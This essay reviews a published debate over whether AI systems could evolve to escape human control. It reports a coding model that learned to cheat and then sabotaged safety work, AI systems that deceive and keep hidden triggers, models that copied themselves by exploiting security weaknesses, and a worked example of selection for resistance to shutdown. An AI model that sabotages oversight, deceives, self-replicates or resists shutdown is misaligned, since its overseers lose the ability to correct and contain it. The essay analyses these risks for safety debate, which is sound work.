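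Attempts to control AI systems can also select for systems that evade control. Suppose each clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying agents but only half of a rare evasive kind, and the survivors multiply between clean-ups. Each clean-up then makes the evasive kind fifty times more common relative to the ordinary kind. If it starts at one in 10,000, it makes up about 0.5% of the population after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. Müller and colleagues compare this to how antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They want people to keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

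### Does the comparison with domestic animals hold?

Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with domestic animals. Their main objection is that breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which hardly affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could close the intelligence gap that makes control possible. Boudry quotes and answers these objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

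Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only make moves in a game, and no move would help it escape. His stronger and more general point is that being more intelligent doesn't give a system a reason to escape.

He goes too far, though, when he says that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The coding model that Anthropic researchers taught to cheat went on to sabotage safety work, although nobody programmed it to and it had no such evolutionary history. This shows that unwanted tendencies can arise in other ways, though it isn't evidence of a desire to survive.

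Müller and colleagues also argue that control over AI is not centralised, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many users then decide which versions spread. Boudry points out that dogs and crops had thousands of independent breeders too, and that varied preferences should produce varied results rather than one selfish type. That seems right as long as the preferences differ. If nearly all users prefer agents that finish tasks without asking permission, they will select for the same trait without coordinating.

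Some users will want harmful traits. Platforms may select for engagement, and attackers for the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that this is breeding by people with bad intentions, not blind evolution. This is a good answer to who is responsible, but an agent that evades filters poses the same control problem whether a criminal selected it or it evolved unaided.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive and that hidden triggers can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks that language models mostly appear deceptive because they continue whatever story they are given. He adds that developers select against deception by retraining models that deceive. But retraining only selects against the deception that developers detect, so selection doesn't remove undetected deception and may even favor it over honesty.

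Both sides also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as support. Müller and colleagues think such systems are moving closer to an ecosystem, because the agents also improve their own ability to produce new agents. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right if the criterion is control over selection. But the agents already supply their own variation, so only the tests and the closed environment separate the system from an ecosystem.

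### How close is an ecosystem scenario?

Boudry then wrote to PNAS that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that uncertainty is no reason to delay when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. They also gave reasons to worry about breeding and escape.

They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can test a complex AI system only by watching what it does, and such tests can miss rare failures. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million tasks after release would lead to about 100 catastrophes. This argument applies to any system that people judge by its behaviour, including a single trained network, so it doesn't depend on evolution.

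As for escape, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 study in which language models copied themselves by exploiting security weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that it makes a move to an ecosystem scenario possible. That is a fair reading, since evolution would also require copies that differ in heritable ways and survive long enough to compete.

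Boudry himself expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He doesn't expect this to be the end of the world, because people have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and well-behaved AIs could help hunt the feral ones. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs still have many of the traits breeders gave their ancestors. Feral AI systems might likewise start out fairly docile, but they wouldn't stay docile if that made them much easier to delete.

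The disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is. In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether a whole system, including the software around the model, has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

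### Directed variation or chosen criteria?

This dispute tends to merge two questions. One is whether the variation is random or directed, and the other is who or what sets the criterion of selection. The answers can occur in any combination:

| | People select for traits they want | Whatever survives and copies itself spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Random variation** | Dog breeding: gentle dogs, or fierce ones if the breeder prefers | Tierra: parasites |
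| **Directed variation** | Darwin Gödel Machine: better programming agents | Feral AI agents that rewrite their own code (hypothetical): probably agents that are better at spreading and avoiding deletion |

Switching between random and directed variation (the rows) changes the speed of the process more than the kind of result, while switching the selection criterion (the columns) changes which traits win. Selfishness appears in both rows of the right-hand column, so Hendrycks's argument depends mainly on the selection criterion. He is right not to require random mutations, and Boudry and Friederich are right that guided selection matters more than directed variation.

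The table is only an illustration, since dogs and programs differ in many other ways, and one of its cells is hypothetical. A better test would be to run Tierra twice, once with random mutations and once with a language model writing them, and compare how soon parasites appear.

Directed variation can still change the result if its target differs from what selection rewards, as the Price equation shows. Suppose two versions of an AI agent are equally common. One resists shutdown in 10% of tests and the other in 30%, so the average is 20%. If people copy the second version 1.5 times as often, selection raises the average to 22%. But if developers also make every new copy two percentage points less resistant than the version it was copied from, the average stays at 20%. With a five-point reduction, it falls to 17%, even though people still copy the more resistant version more often.

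This is the developmental bias that Hendrycks's precise conditions exclude. To use it, developers must be able to measure the trait, and all of them must make the correction. If only the developers of the less resistant version make it, the more resistant version's share keeps growing, and the average eventually approaches 30%.

Directed variation can also work against the people who control selection, for example if a model proposes successors that share its goals and score as well as any others on the benchmark.
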